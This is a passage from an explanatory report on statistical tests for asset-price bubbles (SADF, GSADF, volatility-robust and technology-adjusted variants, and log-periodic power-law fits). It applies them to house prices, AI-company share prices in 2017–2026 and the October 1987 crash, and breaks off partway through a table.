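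| Length of first and second bubble | SADF dating | SADF restarted after each bubble | GSADF dating | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 periods | 1.05 | 1.89 | 1.83 | 1.06 |
| 15 and 15 periods | 1.28 | 1.95 | 1.94 | 1.48 |
| 10 and 20 periods | 1.71 | 1.85 | 1.86 | 1.68 |

The first row confirms the theory. After a long first bubble, SADF dating almost never reports the second.

When the series contained only one bubble, GSADF dating reported about 1.25 bubbles on average, so it split some bubbles or added false ones. It dated at least one episode in 79% to 84% of series with a 10-period bubble and in 95% to 98% with a 20-period bubble. These percentages slightly overstate how often it found the true bubble, since they include any series with a dated episode, whether or not the date matches.

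Some delay is unavoidable. In these simulations the series starts at 100, random steps have a standard deviation of 6.79, and a bubble adds about 6.3% a period. If a bubble began at 100, its first step would therefore be smaller than a typical random step. After five periods it would have added about 36, while random steps would typically have moved the series by 15. The climb would begin to stand out only then, and a smaller root or noisier data would lengthen the delay.

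Whether another test would do better depends on the kind of bubble. Homm and Breitung (2010), in *Testing for Speculative Bubbles in Stock Markets*, compared several methods on series that change once, at an unknown date, from a random walk to explosive growth. A Chow-type test, which looks for a break in the regression at each possible date, had the highest power and estimated the date of the change reliably, but it assumes that the explosive phase continues to the end of the sample. For bubbles that repeatedly collapse, SADF was the most powerful among the tests they compared, which did not include GSADF, and CUSUM came second.

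Monschang and Wilfling (2021) give the least favourable assessment in *Sup-ADF-style bubble-detection methods under test*. Most of the tests they examined had badly inflated false positive rates when prices showed leverage effects, where volatility rises after prices fall. The tests also often had low power against a more flexible type of bubble. Of the two BSADF dating procedures they compared, the one that generally gave better dates also frequently reported bubbles that did not exist. On 45 years of Nasdaq data, the dates from both procedures changed with the data frequency, so an estimated date depends partly on how often the analyst chooses to sample prices.

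### A 5% risk every month

A poor choice of how many past changes to include in the regression can make the GSADF test unreliable. Phillips and colleagues tested the rule used for the Nasdaq, along with simpler ones, on simulated series without bubbles, at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. The table shows the actual rates for 400 observations.

| How the analyst chooses the number of past changes | SADF | GSADF |
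|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| Always three | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| By BIC, a standard criterion that penalises extra terms | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| By dropping insignificant ones, from a maximum of 12 | 13.7% | 79.0% |

The problem is worse for the GSADF test because many of its windows are short, and a regression with 12 extra terms and 40 observations can fit noise very closely. The draft therefore recommends a small fixed number of extra terms.

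Drift is a separate problem for GSADF, as it is for SADF. Psaradakis and Sola (2023) argue that many financial series have enough drift to make the tests reject the unit root too often at the usual critical values.

Even with a perfectly specified regression, GSADF dating, like SADF dating, has a 5% risk of a false alarm at each monthly test. Over the 1,645 test dates in the S&P 500 record, a series with no bubble would exceed the critical value in about 82 months on average. These false alarms would come in clusters, because neighbouring windows share most of their data, and a cluster looks much like a short episode. In theory, analysts avoid this by lowering the 5% towards zero as the sample grows, but according to the draft, researchers often leave it at 5%.

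Phillips and Shi proposed a bootstrap, a method that builds artificial data out of the real data, to set a critical value for a whole period of monitoring:

1. Fit the ADF regression to the full record with the root fixed at 1, and keep the errors.
2. Build an artificial series from randomly drawn errors, each multiplied by a random number from the standard normal distribution. Its length is the minimum window plus the monitoring period.
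3. Compute BSADF at every test date in the artificial series and keep the largest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 such values.
5. Use the value that only 5% of them exceed as the critical value.

The S&P 500 test uses a 24-month monitoring period, which limits the chance of at least one false alarm to 5% in two years. The test dates span nearly 42 years, or about 21 such periods. If the periods were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over the whole span would be about 66%. A longer monitoring period would lower that risk, but it would also raise the critical value and so delay the detection of real bubbles.

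The random multipliers also protect the test against changing volatility. But the artificial series contain no drift, so the bootstrap does not solve the problem that Psaradakis and Sola raised.

### House-price monitoring

Central-bank researchers have used the method mainly to study housing. Phillips and Shi list studies by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the central bank of Colombia and the Bank of Israel on their local property markets. The most regular user is the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which publishes "exuberance indicators" based on a method that Pavlidis, Yusupova and colleagues developed from the GSADF test. The underlying database has quarterly house prices and incomes for 26 countries since 1975 (Martínez García, 2024, *How to Spot Housing Bubbles*).

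Each update of the Dallas Fed's *International House Price Database* appears three months late so that enough countries can report, which adds to the statistical delay. Quarterly data also weaken the test, which loses much of its power on series with several bubbles when observations are less frequent.

The bank's economists make modest claims for the indicators. Martínez García likens them to blood pressure, a warning sign that a doctor can read without a full model of the patient. A Dallas Fed presentation from 2022 calls exuberance a symptom and "not necessarily a diagnosis". It advises users to also check the ratios of prices to rents and incomes, and to concentrate on episodes lasting more than a year, because shorter ones seldom leave prices far out of line with fundamentals. Following this advice reduces false alarms but means waiting a year before acting.

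In 2022 the bank applied a refined version to the United States. According to ForConstructionPros' *Dallas Federal Reserve Rings a Housing-Bubble Alarm*, the economists first used incomes, rents and long-term interest rates to predict the price-to-rent ratio, then tested the unexplained remainder for explosive behaviour. They found that the ratio had risen since the start of 2020 beyond what these fundamentals could explain. Accounting for fundamentals first partly answers the objection that a changing discount rate can mimic a bubble, though only for the fundamentals in the regression.

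Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the Dallas Fed's warnings preceded a fall in prices. Such a count would need a rule for what qualifies as a hit, and the indicators come with no forecast of when prices should fall or by how much. For example, Better Dwelling's *US Federal Reserve Indicators Show Canadian Real Estate Buyers Still "Exuberant"* reported that Canada had crossed the exuberance threshold in the second quarter of 2015 and stayed above it for 11 quarters. The housing-news site expected a correction and added that prices often drop below fundamentals afterwards, "but sometimes not", so almost no outcome would prove the warning wrong.

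The economist Eugene Fama said in 2016 that identifying a bubble means being able to predict that it will end, and that no existing test could do this (quoted in Vriz and Grossi, 2024, *Green Bubbles*). The GSADF method dates the end of an episode only after the fact and does not try to predict it.

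## AI share prices, 2017–2026: when a test calls new technology a bubble

Economists who applied the GSADF test and related tests to the AI boom reached opposite conclusions about the same companies. Most of this work concerns the Nasdaq index and the "Magnificent Seven", the US technology companies Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Sarkar and Wells (2026) report in *Is There an AI Bubble?* that Nvidia's share price rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024. Chen and colleagues report that the Nasdaq index nearly doubled between October 2022 and early 2025.

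### What the test's own authors found

Peter Phillips and Shuping Shi, who helped devise the GSADF test, have also argued that AI shares were in a bubble. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom*, used the test to date explosive episodes between January 2017 and January 2025. For individual shares, they controlled for market and industry factors, because a share that follows an explosive index will look explosive too.

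They found bubbles in the Nasdaq and in all seven companies. Between January 2017 and December 2021, Nvidia and Microsoft had the longest episodes, and Nvidia and Tesla grew fastest. From December 2022 to January 2025, the index and the share prices of every company except Apple again showed explosive growth. So part of the evidence predates the late-2022 release of the large language models that set off the current boom.

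Basele and colleagues also estimated how explosive the share prices were, with weaker results. They distinguished between two kinds of root above 1. For T observations, a mildly explosive root is 1 + c/T^α with α below 1, as in the two-bubble simulations, and a local-to-unity root is 1 + c/T, which is much closer to 1. With c = 1, α = 0.6 and 400 observations, the mildly explosive root is 1.027 and multiplies a shock about 51,000 times over the whole record. The local-to-unity root is 1.0025 and multiplies it only 2.7 times, so it is hard to distinguish from a unit root in noisy data. They found evidence of mildly explosive growth only for Nvidia and Tesla in 2017–2021, but evidence of local-to-unity roots for all the assets in both periods.

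*From Innovation to Speculation* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2026), a follow-up paper, reports clear signs of a bubble in most of the seven shares, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia. It warns that investors in index funds may be less diversified than they think.

### How changing volatility imitates an explosive root

The usual critical values come from simulated series whose random steps have the same average size throughout. Technology share prices go through calm and turbulent periods, and a turbulent period after a calm one can produce a high ADF statistic by chance.

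Suppose a series stays at 0 for ten periods and then takes two steps of 5, each equally likely to go up or down. If both steps go the same way, the average change is small when the series starts from 0 and large when it starts from the new level, so the estimated root is 1.91 and the ADF statistic is 2.9. If the steps go in opposite directions, the statistic is −3.5. Half of all such series therefore give a statistic of 2.9, although none is explosive. Under constant volatility, fewer than 1% of statistics would be that high.

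One remedy is the wild bootstrap, which Harvey, Leybourne, Sollis and Taylor applied to the SADF test in 2016. The analyst multiplies each change in the series by a random number with a mean of zero, adds up the results to form an artificial series and computes the test statistic for it. Repeating this many times gives the critical value. Each change keeps its original date, so the artificial series are volatile at the same times as the real one, but the random signs destroy any explosive pattern. In the example above, with multipliers from the standard normal distribution, a quarter of the artificial series would have a statistic of 2.9 or more, so the test would not reject. The method may reduce the test's power, because a real bubble also produces large changes, which raise the critical value.

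Phillips and Shi's monitoring bootstrap draws its errors at random, so it reproduces how often large errors occur but not when they occur. Sarkar and Wells therefore class it as a method for constant volatility.

### A volatility-robust test of twelve companies

Sarkar and Wells kept the growing windows of the SADF test but derived new critical values for series with persistent changes in volatility. They ran the test on daily prices of the Magnificent Seven and five other companies that supply or use AI technology: TSMC, Broadcom, ASML, Micron and Palantir.

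The robust test classified far fewer shares as explosive than the original SADF test did. For 2018–2020, the original test classified 10 of 11 shares as explosive (Palantir was not yet listed for most of the period), while the robust test classified only Tesla as explosive. For 2022–2026, the original test classified 11 of 12 as explosive and the robust test six: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. The robust test found no explosive episode in the Nasdaq index for 2020–2026, but it did find one from April 1995 to September 2000, so it can detect a boom in the index.

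Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's episode to January–August 2024 in one place and to November 2023–September 2024 in another. Either way, it ended before the share price reached $147 in November 2024, so the end of an episode may have little to do with a crash. Episodes in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began in September or October 2025 and were still under way when the data ended in 2026.

The end dates also depend on an unusual pair of thresholds. The test statistic is the estimated root minus 1, multiplied by the number of observations n. An episode starts when the statistic exceeds log(n)/10 and ends when it falls below log(n)/2. With 1,000 observations, the thresholds are 0.69 and 3.45, so a statistic of 2 meets both conditions. Sarkar and Wells use different thresholds for starting and ending an episode because the statistic has a different distribution once a series has been explosive. They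 also require the statistic to stay above the first threshold for two months, and below the second for one, which filters out brief crossings.

It is harder to tell whether the robust test is right about the shares on which the two tests disagree. Sarkar and Wells call the original test's results incorrect largely because so many simultaneous bubbles seem economically implausible. But shares of companies in the same boom move together, so several could be explosive at once. Sarkar and Wells's main simulations measure how often each test detects a real bubble (its power), not how often it reports a false one. With the most variable volatility they tried, the robust test detected the bubble's start in 66% of series and the original in 62%.

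The theory behind the robust test also requires the average variance to settle early in the record. Temporary changes in volatility are allowed, but a lasting increase halfway through would violate the assumption. The starting threshold corresponds to a 10% false positive rate, so one false positive among twelve shares would be unsurprising. Sarkar and Wells computed 95% confidence intervals for the roots in 2022–2026, and only Micron's lay entirely above 1.

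### Accelerating prices without a bubble

Correcting for volatility helps when the price follows a unit root. Chen and colleagues consider a price that has no bubble but still accelerates because investors foresee the profits from a new technology.

Their model starts with dividends. The log of the dividend, d, grows as follows:

d_t − d_(t−1) = c + δ_t + ε_t

Here c is ordinary growth, ε is a random error and δ is the extra growth that the technology brings. This extra growth is zero before adoption, rises to a peak as the technology spreads, and returns to zero once it is fully absorbed. Investors know this hump-shaped path in advance and require a constant return. The log of the fundamental value is then the log dividend plus a constant plus a term V for the growth still to come:

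V_t = δ_(t+1) + ρ·δ_(t+2) + ρ²·δ_(t+3) + …

The discount factor ρ is slightly below 1, and V_t = (V_(t−1) − δ_t)/ρ. Until the technology starts to raise dividends, δ is zero, so V grows by a factor of 1/ρ each period. With ρ = 0.95, that is 5.3% a period, or an explosive root of 1.053. A rational bubble in the same model grows at the same expected rate, so a test that uses only prices cannot distinguish a correct forecast of the technology from a bubble before the profits arrive.

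The hump in Chen and colleagues' simulations starts in period 80, peaks at 0.15 in period 110 and ends in period 200. The table shows the formula's results for this hump. The last column compares the price-dividend ratio with what it would be without the technology.

| Period | Extra dividend growth, δ | Growth still to come, V | Price–dividend ratio, normal = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
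| 60 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| 80 | 0 | 1.43 | 4.2 |
| 90 | 0.05 | 2.05 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.41 | 11.1 |
| 110 | 0.15 | 2.34 | 10.4 |
| 150 | 0.08 | 1.05 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The ratio quadruples before the technology has added anything to dividends. It starts to fall while the extra growth is still increasing, because less of that growth lies ahead, and it eventually falls 90% from its peak. On a chart this would look like a bubble and its collapse, even though every price is correct.

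Chen and colleagues ran the GSADF test at the 5% level on simulated series of 300 periods, none of which contained a bubble. They tested both the log price, after removing a straight-line trend, and the log of the price–dividend ratio.

| Peak of the extra growth | Rejections, log price | Rejections, price–dividend ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.04 | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.06 | 20.5% | 29.5% |
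| 0.08 | 34.0% | 64.0% |
| 0.10 | 56.5% | 91.5% |
| 0.14 | 91.0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% |

Dividing the price by dividends, the usual way to account for fundamentals, makes the problem worse at most of these peaks. The ratio removes past dividend growth but keeps all of V. Other hump shapes gave similar results for the log price. When investors had to learn how large the technology's effect would be, the rejection rate for the price–dividend ratio rose further, from 10.4% to as much as 29.0% at a peak of 0.04.

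The false-positive rates of 93% and 100% assume a peak of 0.15. Chen and colleagues estimate a peak of only about 0.07 for the dot-com boom, for which the table implies a rate between roughly 20% and 64%. For AI they suggest 0.10 to 0.20, because earnings at the Magnificent Seven grew by 30% to 50% in 2023–2024. But those figures cover two years at seven very successful companies, whereas the simulated hump lasts 120 periods. At a peak of 0.15, the extra growth adds up to 9 in logs, which makes dividends about 8,100 times higher than they would have been without it. Even a peak of 0.07 makes them 67 times higher. The log approximation behind the formula also assumes that the price–dividend ratio stays near its average, so it is less reliable when the ratio rises elevenfold. The simulations show that a foreseen technology can cause false positives, but the rate for a realistic boom is uncertain.

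### Removing the technology from the price

In the simulations, subtracting the technology's true contribution brings the false positive rate back to 4.5% or less. With real data nobody knows that contribution, so Chen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Choose a training period that is assumed to contain no bubble.
2. Over that period, regress the log of the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq on three measures of technology: investment in information technology (IT), patent grants and total factor productivity, which is the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.
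3. Use the estimated coefficients to calculate a fundamental value for the later years.
4. Subtract it from the actual log price and run the GSADF test on the gap.

For the dot-com boom, the regression was trained on data from 1975–1990. The standard test gave a statistic of 2.199, just above the 5% critical value of 2.175, and dated explosive episodes to May 1996 and November 1999–March 2000. The SADF test had dated the start of the boom earlier, to mid-1995. After the adjustment, the statistic fell to 1.952, above the 10% critical value of 1.918 but below the 5% one, and only one episode remained, from December 1999 to March 2000. On this reading, improving technology explains much of the rise, and speculation became the main driver near the peak.

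That result is fragile. The rejection disappears when the technology measures come from three or six months earlier, or when the training period ends in 1988 or 1992. Chen and colleagues report ten versions of the adjustment for the dot-com years, including those that leave out one measure, and only four reject at the 10% level.

For the AI boom, they trained the regression on 2006–2019 and tested the gap over 2006–2025. The statistic was −0.275, far below the 10% critical value of 1.810. In 2020–2025 the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below the value implied by the technology measures. They then varied the end of the training period month by month over ten years, and none of the 121 versions rejected the null hypothesis. One version with nine explanatory variables, including macroeconomic ones, rejected it at the 10% level.

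For the index, however, the standard test on data for 1975–2025 found no explosive episode in 2020–2025, so there was no AI-era false positive to remove. The test rejected the null hypothesis at the 10% level only because of the dot-com boom. Basele and colleagues, by contrast, found that the Nasdaq was explosive. The length of the record may explain part of the difference. With 611 months of data, the smallest permitted window is 50 months. The climb from October 2022 to early 2025 lasted only about 27 months, so every window that covers it includes nearly two years of other data. Under the same rule, a monthly record that began in 2017 would allow windows as short as about 19 months.

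The adjustment changed the results more for individual companies. Chen and colleagues estimated each share's fundamental value from the company's revenue and research spending per share. Nvidia's statistic fell from 4.155, well above the 1% critical value, to 1.531, which is not significant even at the 10% level. The test also no longer rejected the null hypothesis for Microsoft and Alphabet. Tesla's statistic rose from 2.817 to 4.696, and the test rejected the null hypothesis for Apple only after the adjustment.

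| Asset | Basele and colleagues: GSADF with controls, December 2022 to January 2025 | Sarkar and Wells: original SADF, 2022–2026 | Sarkar and Wells: volatility-robust, 2022–2026 | Chen and colleagues: GSADF, record to 2026 | Chen and colleagues: technology-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | explosive | explosive | explosive | explosive (10% level) | no |
| Amazon | explosive | explosive | no | no | no |
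| Apple | no | explosive | no | no | explosive, in the 2000s |
| Meta | explosive | explosive | no | no | no |
| Microsoft | explosive | explosive | no | explosive | no |
| Nvidia | explosive | explosive | explosive | explosive | no |
| Tesla | explosive | no | no | explosive, mainly 2020–2021 | explosive, in 2020–2021 |
| Nasdaq index | explosive | not given | no (2020–2026) | no (2020–2025) | no (2020–2025) |

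No two columns show the same results for all seven companies. Some of the differences arise because the tests cover different periods, and a test on a company's whole history can reject because of an episode long before the AI boom. The rest come from different choices about volatility, windows and fundamentals. Results are most consistent for Nvidia and Alphabet, where four of the five tests agree.

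### What the adjustment can miss

A stock market boom can raise the technology measures. High share prices make it easier for companies to raise money, which they may spend on computers, research and patents. The adjustment then counts part of the bubble's effect as fundamental value. If each unit of bubble raises estimated fundamental value by 0.6, only 0.4 of the bubble remains in the gap between the share price and that estimate. If the increase is 1 or more, no bubble remains to detect.

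The size of this effect depends on the regression's coefficients. In the AI-era regression, a rise of 1 in the log of IT investment goes with a rise of 2.14 in the log price. A bubble that raised the price by 22% (0.20 in logs) would therefore disappear from the gap if it also raised IT investment by about 10%. In the dot-com regression the coefficient was 0.456, so the same bubble would have had to raise investment by 55% to disappear.

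Feedback of this kind is plausible for AI because much of the boom is IT investment. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that data-centre sales made up $75.2 billion of Nvidia's $81.6 billion revenue in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. If high valuations encourage other companies to build data centres, Nvidia's revenue also rises, and the company-level adjustment counts that revenue as a fundamental.

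Chen and colleagues looked for such feedback by testing whether share returns helped predict the technology measures. They found no sign of it from January 2023 to December 2025, but those tests used at most 35 months of data and would have missed a slow response. In the calmer months they used for comparison, returns did help predict productivity.

The coefficients are also unstable. A formal test rejected constant coefficients in both training periods, and the coefficient on IT investment ranges from 0.35 to 2.65 depending on where the AI-era training period ends. The 121 non-rejections are somewhat reassuring, but Chen and colleagues got the same result for the AI years when they replaced the technology measures with consumer sentiment, expected market volatility or industrial production. The lack of a rejection therefore doesn't show that technology in particular explains the price.

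The AI-era regression is also meaningful only if the price and the technology measures are cointegrated, since unrelated series that both trend upwards can fit each other closely. Chen and colleagues report a test statistic of −2.67 against a 1% critical value of −2.58, but that critical value is meant for a series observed directly. The standard 1% value for the residuals of a regression on three other series is about −4.6, and the test does not establish cointegration by that standard.

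These weaknesses affect the dot-com and AI results differently. Positive feedback shrinks the bubble in the gap, so the dot-com rejection, which survives the adjustment, if anything understates the bubble. The AI non-rejection only limits how much explosive behaviour remains after the adjustment, and Chen and colleagues describe it as a bound rather than proof that speculation is absent. Even perfect knowledge of the technology doesn't guarantee prompt detection. In an illustrative simulation where a bubble began in period 100 and lasted 100 periods, the adjusted test first detected it in period 184, while the standard test gave a false alarm in period 59.

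### How defenders of the standard test can answer

A price that accelerates because of a foreseen technology does not follow a unit root, so the GSADF test correctly rejects the unit-root null. But the explosive price does not imply a bubble, just as it does not when a changing discount rate makes fundamentals explosive. A rejection therefore does not support the phrase "speculative bubbles" without further evidence.

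Basele and colleagues' controls provide some of that evidence. If a technology raises the expected profits of a whole industry, an industry factor should absorb much of the effect. It would not absorb profits that go mainly to one company, as Nvidia's early lead in AI chips may have done. The controls may also remove an industry-wide bubble.

Defenders can also point to crashes. In the basic model of Chen and colleagues, the price–dividend ratio falls after its peak, but dividends grow fast enough that the expected price never falls. Explaining a crash like the Nasdaq's after March 2000 without a bubble therefore requires bad news, such as evidence that the technology will be less profitable than investors had hoped. The version of the model with learning allows for such news, but the analyst has to identify it separately.

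The standard test needs only prices, but the adjusted test also needs a correct model of fundamental value. Wang and Chen call this a joint-test problem, because when a share looks too expensive, either the market or the analyst's model may be wrong. They recommend combining explosive-root tests with cash-flow estimates, measures of investor sentiment and an analysis of whether investment is paying for itself. This would provide more evidence, but the cash-flow estimates would reintroduce uncertainty about fundamentals.

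### Share prices and AI capability

None of these results measures how fast AI systems are improving. A share price depends on the profits investors expect the company to earn and how they discount them. If capability accelerated but competition kept profits low, AI share prices might not rise at all. Prices could also accelerate while capability grew at a constant exponential rate, if more customers adopted the technology or investors raised their forecasts.

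An explosive price can also reflect a forecast of progress rather than progress itself. In the model above, the price–dividend ratio had more than quadrupled before the technology added anything to dividends. The forecast may be wrong, and shares can be overpriced even if it is correct. Wang and Chen give the example of the internet, which became central to the economy although many internet companies of the late 1990s were greatly overvalued.

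Tesla shows how indirect the link between share prices and technological progress can be. Several of these studies found its share price explosive in 2020–2021, and Sarkar and Wells associate the episode with the company's profits, a stock split and its entry into the S&P 500. A test on capability data avoids the dispute over speculation, but a temporary rise in the growth rate could also produce a misleading result there.

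## The crashes of October 1987: fitting log-periodic curves and why the critical time is hard to pin down

On 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 fell by 20.5%, its largest one-day loss. Hong Kong's Hang Seng index lost about half its value in the same crisis. Explosive-root tests are not designed to forecast the dates of crashes, and the SADF test gave no signal for the Nasdaq in the months before this one. The log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model, which physicists developed in the 1990s, is designed to estimate when a boom should end. It fits an accelerating, oscillating curve to prices during the boom, and one of the curve's parameters is this critical time, t_c. The crashes of 1987 became the model's standard examples.

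### From imitation to an accelerating price

Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, in *Crashes as Critical Points*, start with traders who copy one another. Each trader is in one of two states, +1 (buying) or −1 (selling), and chooses it by the rule

s_i = sign(K·Σs_j + σ·ε_i)

The sum covers the trader's neighbours in a network of friends and colleagues, ε is a random private signal with weight σ, and K is the strength of imitation. When K is small, buyers and sellers roughly balance. As K approaches a critical value, larger and larger groups share the same opinion, much as atoms align in a magnet. Eventually, a slight influence can change most traders' opinions at once.

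A crash happens when most traders sell together, so its probability should rise as K nears the critical value. Johansen and colleagues call this probability per unit of time, given that no crash has happened yet, the hazard rate h. They assume that K rises smoothly and reaches its critical value at t_c, and that the hazard rate grows as a power of the time left:

h(t) ∝ (t_c − t)^(−α), with α between 0 and 1

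The paper assumes both the link between imitation and the hazard rate and the range of α. In the simplest network it considers, a square grid, sensitivity to outside influence has an exponent of 7/4. The same exponent in the hazard rate would make the price infinite at t_c, so the paper restricts α on economic grounds.

As in the rational bubbles described earlier, the price must grow faster to offset the risk of a collapse. If a crash would cut the price by a fraction κ, the required growth rate is κ·h. With a possible loss of 30%, a hazard of 2% a month requires growth of 0.6% a month, and a hazard of 20% requires 6%. Adding up this growth over time gives

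ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m, with m = 1 − α and B negative

The oscillations come from a different network. Johansen and colleagues take two linked traders, replace the link with a diamond that contains two new traders, do the same to each of the four new links, and continue. The result is a hierarchy in which a few traders have many connections and most have two. It looks the same only when magnified by certain fixed factors, and this makes the exponent a complex number. Its imaginary part adds a cosine of the logarithm of the time left, and the full formula becomes

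ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

The formula can apply even if real markets do not resemble a diamond lattice. Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets*, also attribute the oscillations to competition between investors who follow trends and investors who buy when prices look low, each reacting with a delay. If several mechanisms can produce the same curve, a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them.

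### Seven parameters

The limits in the table come from Filimonov and Sornette's *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2011). Filimonov and Sornette derive some of these limits from the theory and take others from earlier fits to historical bubbles.

| Parameter | Meaning | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| t_c | critical time, the end of the bubble | after the last observation |
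| A | log price at t_c if no crash has happened | none |
| B | size of the acceleration | below 0 |
| m | shape of the acceleration; a lower m concentrates it near t_c | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| C | size of the oscillations | between −1 and 1 |
| ω | frequency of the oscillations in ln(t_c − t) | 6 to 13 |
| φ | phase, which shifts the oscillations in time | none |

The frequency ω determines how quickly the oscillations shorten. Each one lasts e^(2π/ω) times as long as the next, a ratio of 2.8 when ω is 6 and 1.6 when ω is 13. When ω is below 6, the curve has so few oscillations that they blend into the trend, and when it is above 13, the oscillations start to follow random noise.

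Filimonov and Sornette give |C| < 1 as the condition that keeps the hazard rate positive, but their definitions of B and C imply a stricter condition. Without the oscillations, the growth rate is m·|B|·(t_c − t)^(m−1), and the oscillations can subtract up to |C|·√(m² + ω²)·(t_c − t)^(m−1). With m = 0.5 and ω = 8, the hazard rate stays positive only if |C| is below about 6% of |B|.

The LPPLS price stays finite at the critical time, unlike the hyperbola in the first section, and only its growth rate becomes infinite. When m is positive, (t_c − t)^m shrinks to zero as t approaches t_c, which leaves ln p = A. For example, let m = 0.5, B = −0.5 and C = 0, with time in years. One year before t_c, the price is growing at an annual rate of 25%. That rate reaches 87% one month before t_c and 478% one day before, but the price rises only 65% over the whole year.

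### What the critical time predicts

In this theory t_c is the most probable date of a crash, but a crash can come earlier or not at all. If a crash were certain to come by t_c, there could be no bubble, just as there could be none in an asset with an expiry date. The model of Johansen and colleagues therefore requires some chance that the market reaches t_c without a crash. Yan and colleagues cite preliminary work in which about a third of bubbles ended without one.

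Even an analyst who knew t_c exactly would have only a rough idea of the crash date. The chance of getting from date t to t_c without a crash is e^(−R/κ), where R is the rise in the log price still to come. In the example above R is 0.5, so if a crash would take 30% off the price, the chance of no crash in the final year is 19%. The chance of a crash is 39% in the first six months of that year and 12% in the last month. The last month is the most dangerous single month, but a crash is much more likely to happen before it.

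The theory allows a bubble to end smoothly, so when no crash follows a forecast, defenders of the model can say that this is what happened. Johansen and colleagues do this for October 1997, when Wall Street fell sharply but did not crash after an alarm issued in September. A single failed forecast therefore cannot refute the theory, and testing whether it is useful requires a record of many forecasts.

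### Finding the best curve

The analyst looks for the parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between the curve and the observed log prices. Four of the seven parameters, t_c, m, ω and φ, are difficult to find. Once they are fixed, the formula is linear in A, B and C, and an ordinary regression gives the best values of those three.

A simple search starts from a guess, changes the parameters in whichever direction reduces the error, and stops at a local minimum, where no small change helps. The LPPLS error has many local minima because a slightly different frequency with a shifted phase can match the same peaks. Early researchers used taboo search, which avoids regions it has already visited, or genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate good candidates, but neither method guarantees the best fit.

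Filimonov and Sornette removed the phase from the search by expanding the cosine:

C cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ) = C_1 cos(ω ln(t_c − t)) + C_2 sin(ω ln(t_c − t))

Here C_1 = C cos φ and C_2 = C sin φ. The formula is linear in both, so regression now supplies four parameters (A, B, C_1 and C_2) and only t_c, m and ω remain. The fit then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a value of t_c after the last observation.
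2. Search for the m and ω with the lowest squared error, using regression for the four linear parameters at each trial.
3. Record that lowest error.
4. Repeat for other values of t_c, and plot the error against t_c.

They tried this on the Shanghai Composite index from July 1999 to May 2011, moving a six-month window through the data and letting t_c range from one to 90 days after the window's end. For a given t_c they never found more than three distinct minima, and most windows that qualified as bubbles had only one. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) applies the method to the Iranian stock market.

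The new procedure makes the point of lowest error easier to find, but the error still need not rise steeply around it, so very different values of t_c may fit almost as well.

### The fits to 1987

Johansen and colleagues fitted three curves to the S&P 500 index, rather than its log, over 557 trading days starting in July 1985. The error variance was 113 for an exponential, 107 for a power law with a critical time but no oscillations, and 36 for the log-periodic curve.

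Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from the oscillations. Without them, the accelerating curve fits only slightly better than steady exponential growth, even though it has more parameters. Johansen and colleagues acknowledge that the two are very hard to distinguish over a few years of noisy data, so they concentrate on the log-periodic version. Its t_c was in late September 1987, three weeks before the crash. That is close, but under the theory the crash should come no later than t_c.

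Johansen and Sornette's *Log-periodic power law bubbles in Latin-American and Asian markets* lists two solutions for Hong Kong, one with t_c in mid-October and the other with t_c in early November. Their frequencies ω are 5.2 and 5.6, so both would fail the later requirement that ω be at least 6.

These fits used data almost up to the crash. To see what an analyst could have known earlier, Johansen and colleagues repeated the fit on S&P 500 data cut off at successive dates. The data started in 1980, and for this longer period they used an extended formula with two more parameters, which let the oscillations change frequency. The table shows some of their results. A fit counts as acceptable if its parameters fall within the limits they had set.

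| Data end in | Local minima found | Critical times of the acceptable fits |
|---|---|---|
| January 1985 | 33 | July 1986 |
| December 1985 | 17 | October 1986 to May 1987 (four fits) |
| November 1986 | 22 | October 1987 |
| January 1987 | 18 | September 1987, May 1988 |
| March 1987 | 15 | October 1987, January 1988 |
| May 1987 | 15 | March 1988, April 1988 |
| July 1987 | 14 | December 1987, February 1988, June 1988 |
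| August 1987 | 15 | October 1987, January 1988 (two fits) |

In November 1986, eleven months before the crash, the only acceptable fit gave the right month. Six months later, with more data, both acceptable fits gave dates in the spring of 1988. Johansen and colleagues conclude that the data cannot determine the date of the crash until about a year before it, when the fits begin to converge on that date. But some of the later fits give dates that are months too late, and an analyst at the time could not have known which to believe. Averaging the three fits from August 1987 gives a date in late December.

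They explain the late dates by noting that, in the theory, crashes tend to come before the critical time t_c. That is a reasonable explanation for the overshoot, but it doesn't explain why the estimates move back and forth as data accumulate.

### Two critical times for the same year of data

A small example without noise or oscillations shows why the critical time is hard to pin down. Suppose a price rises from 100 to 140 in twelve months. One analyst fits a power law with t_c in month 18 and m = 0.8, and another chooses month 30 and m = 0.6. Both values of m are well within the accepted range, and each analyst sets A and B so that the curve passes through 100 and 140. The last column shows an exponential through the same two points.

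| Month | t_c = 18, m = 0.8 | t_c = 30, m = 0.6 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 108.1 | 108.1 | 108.8 |
| 6 | 117.3 | 117.3 | 118.3 |
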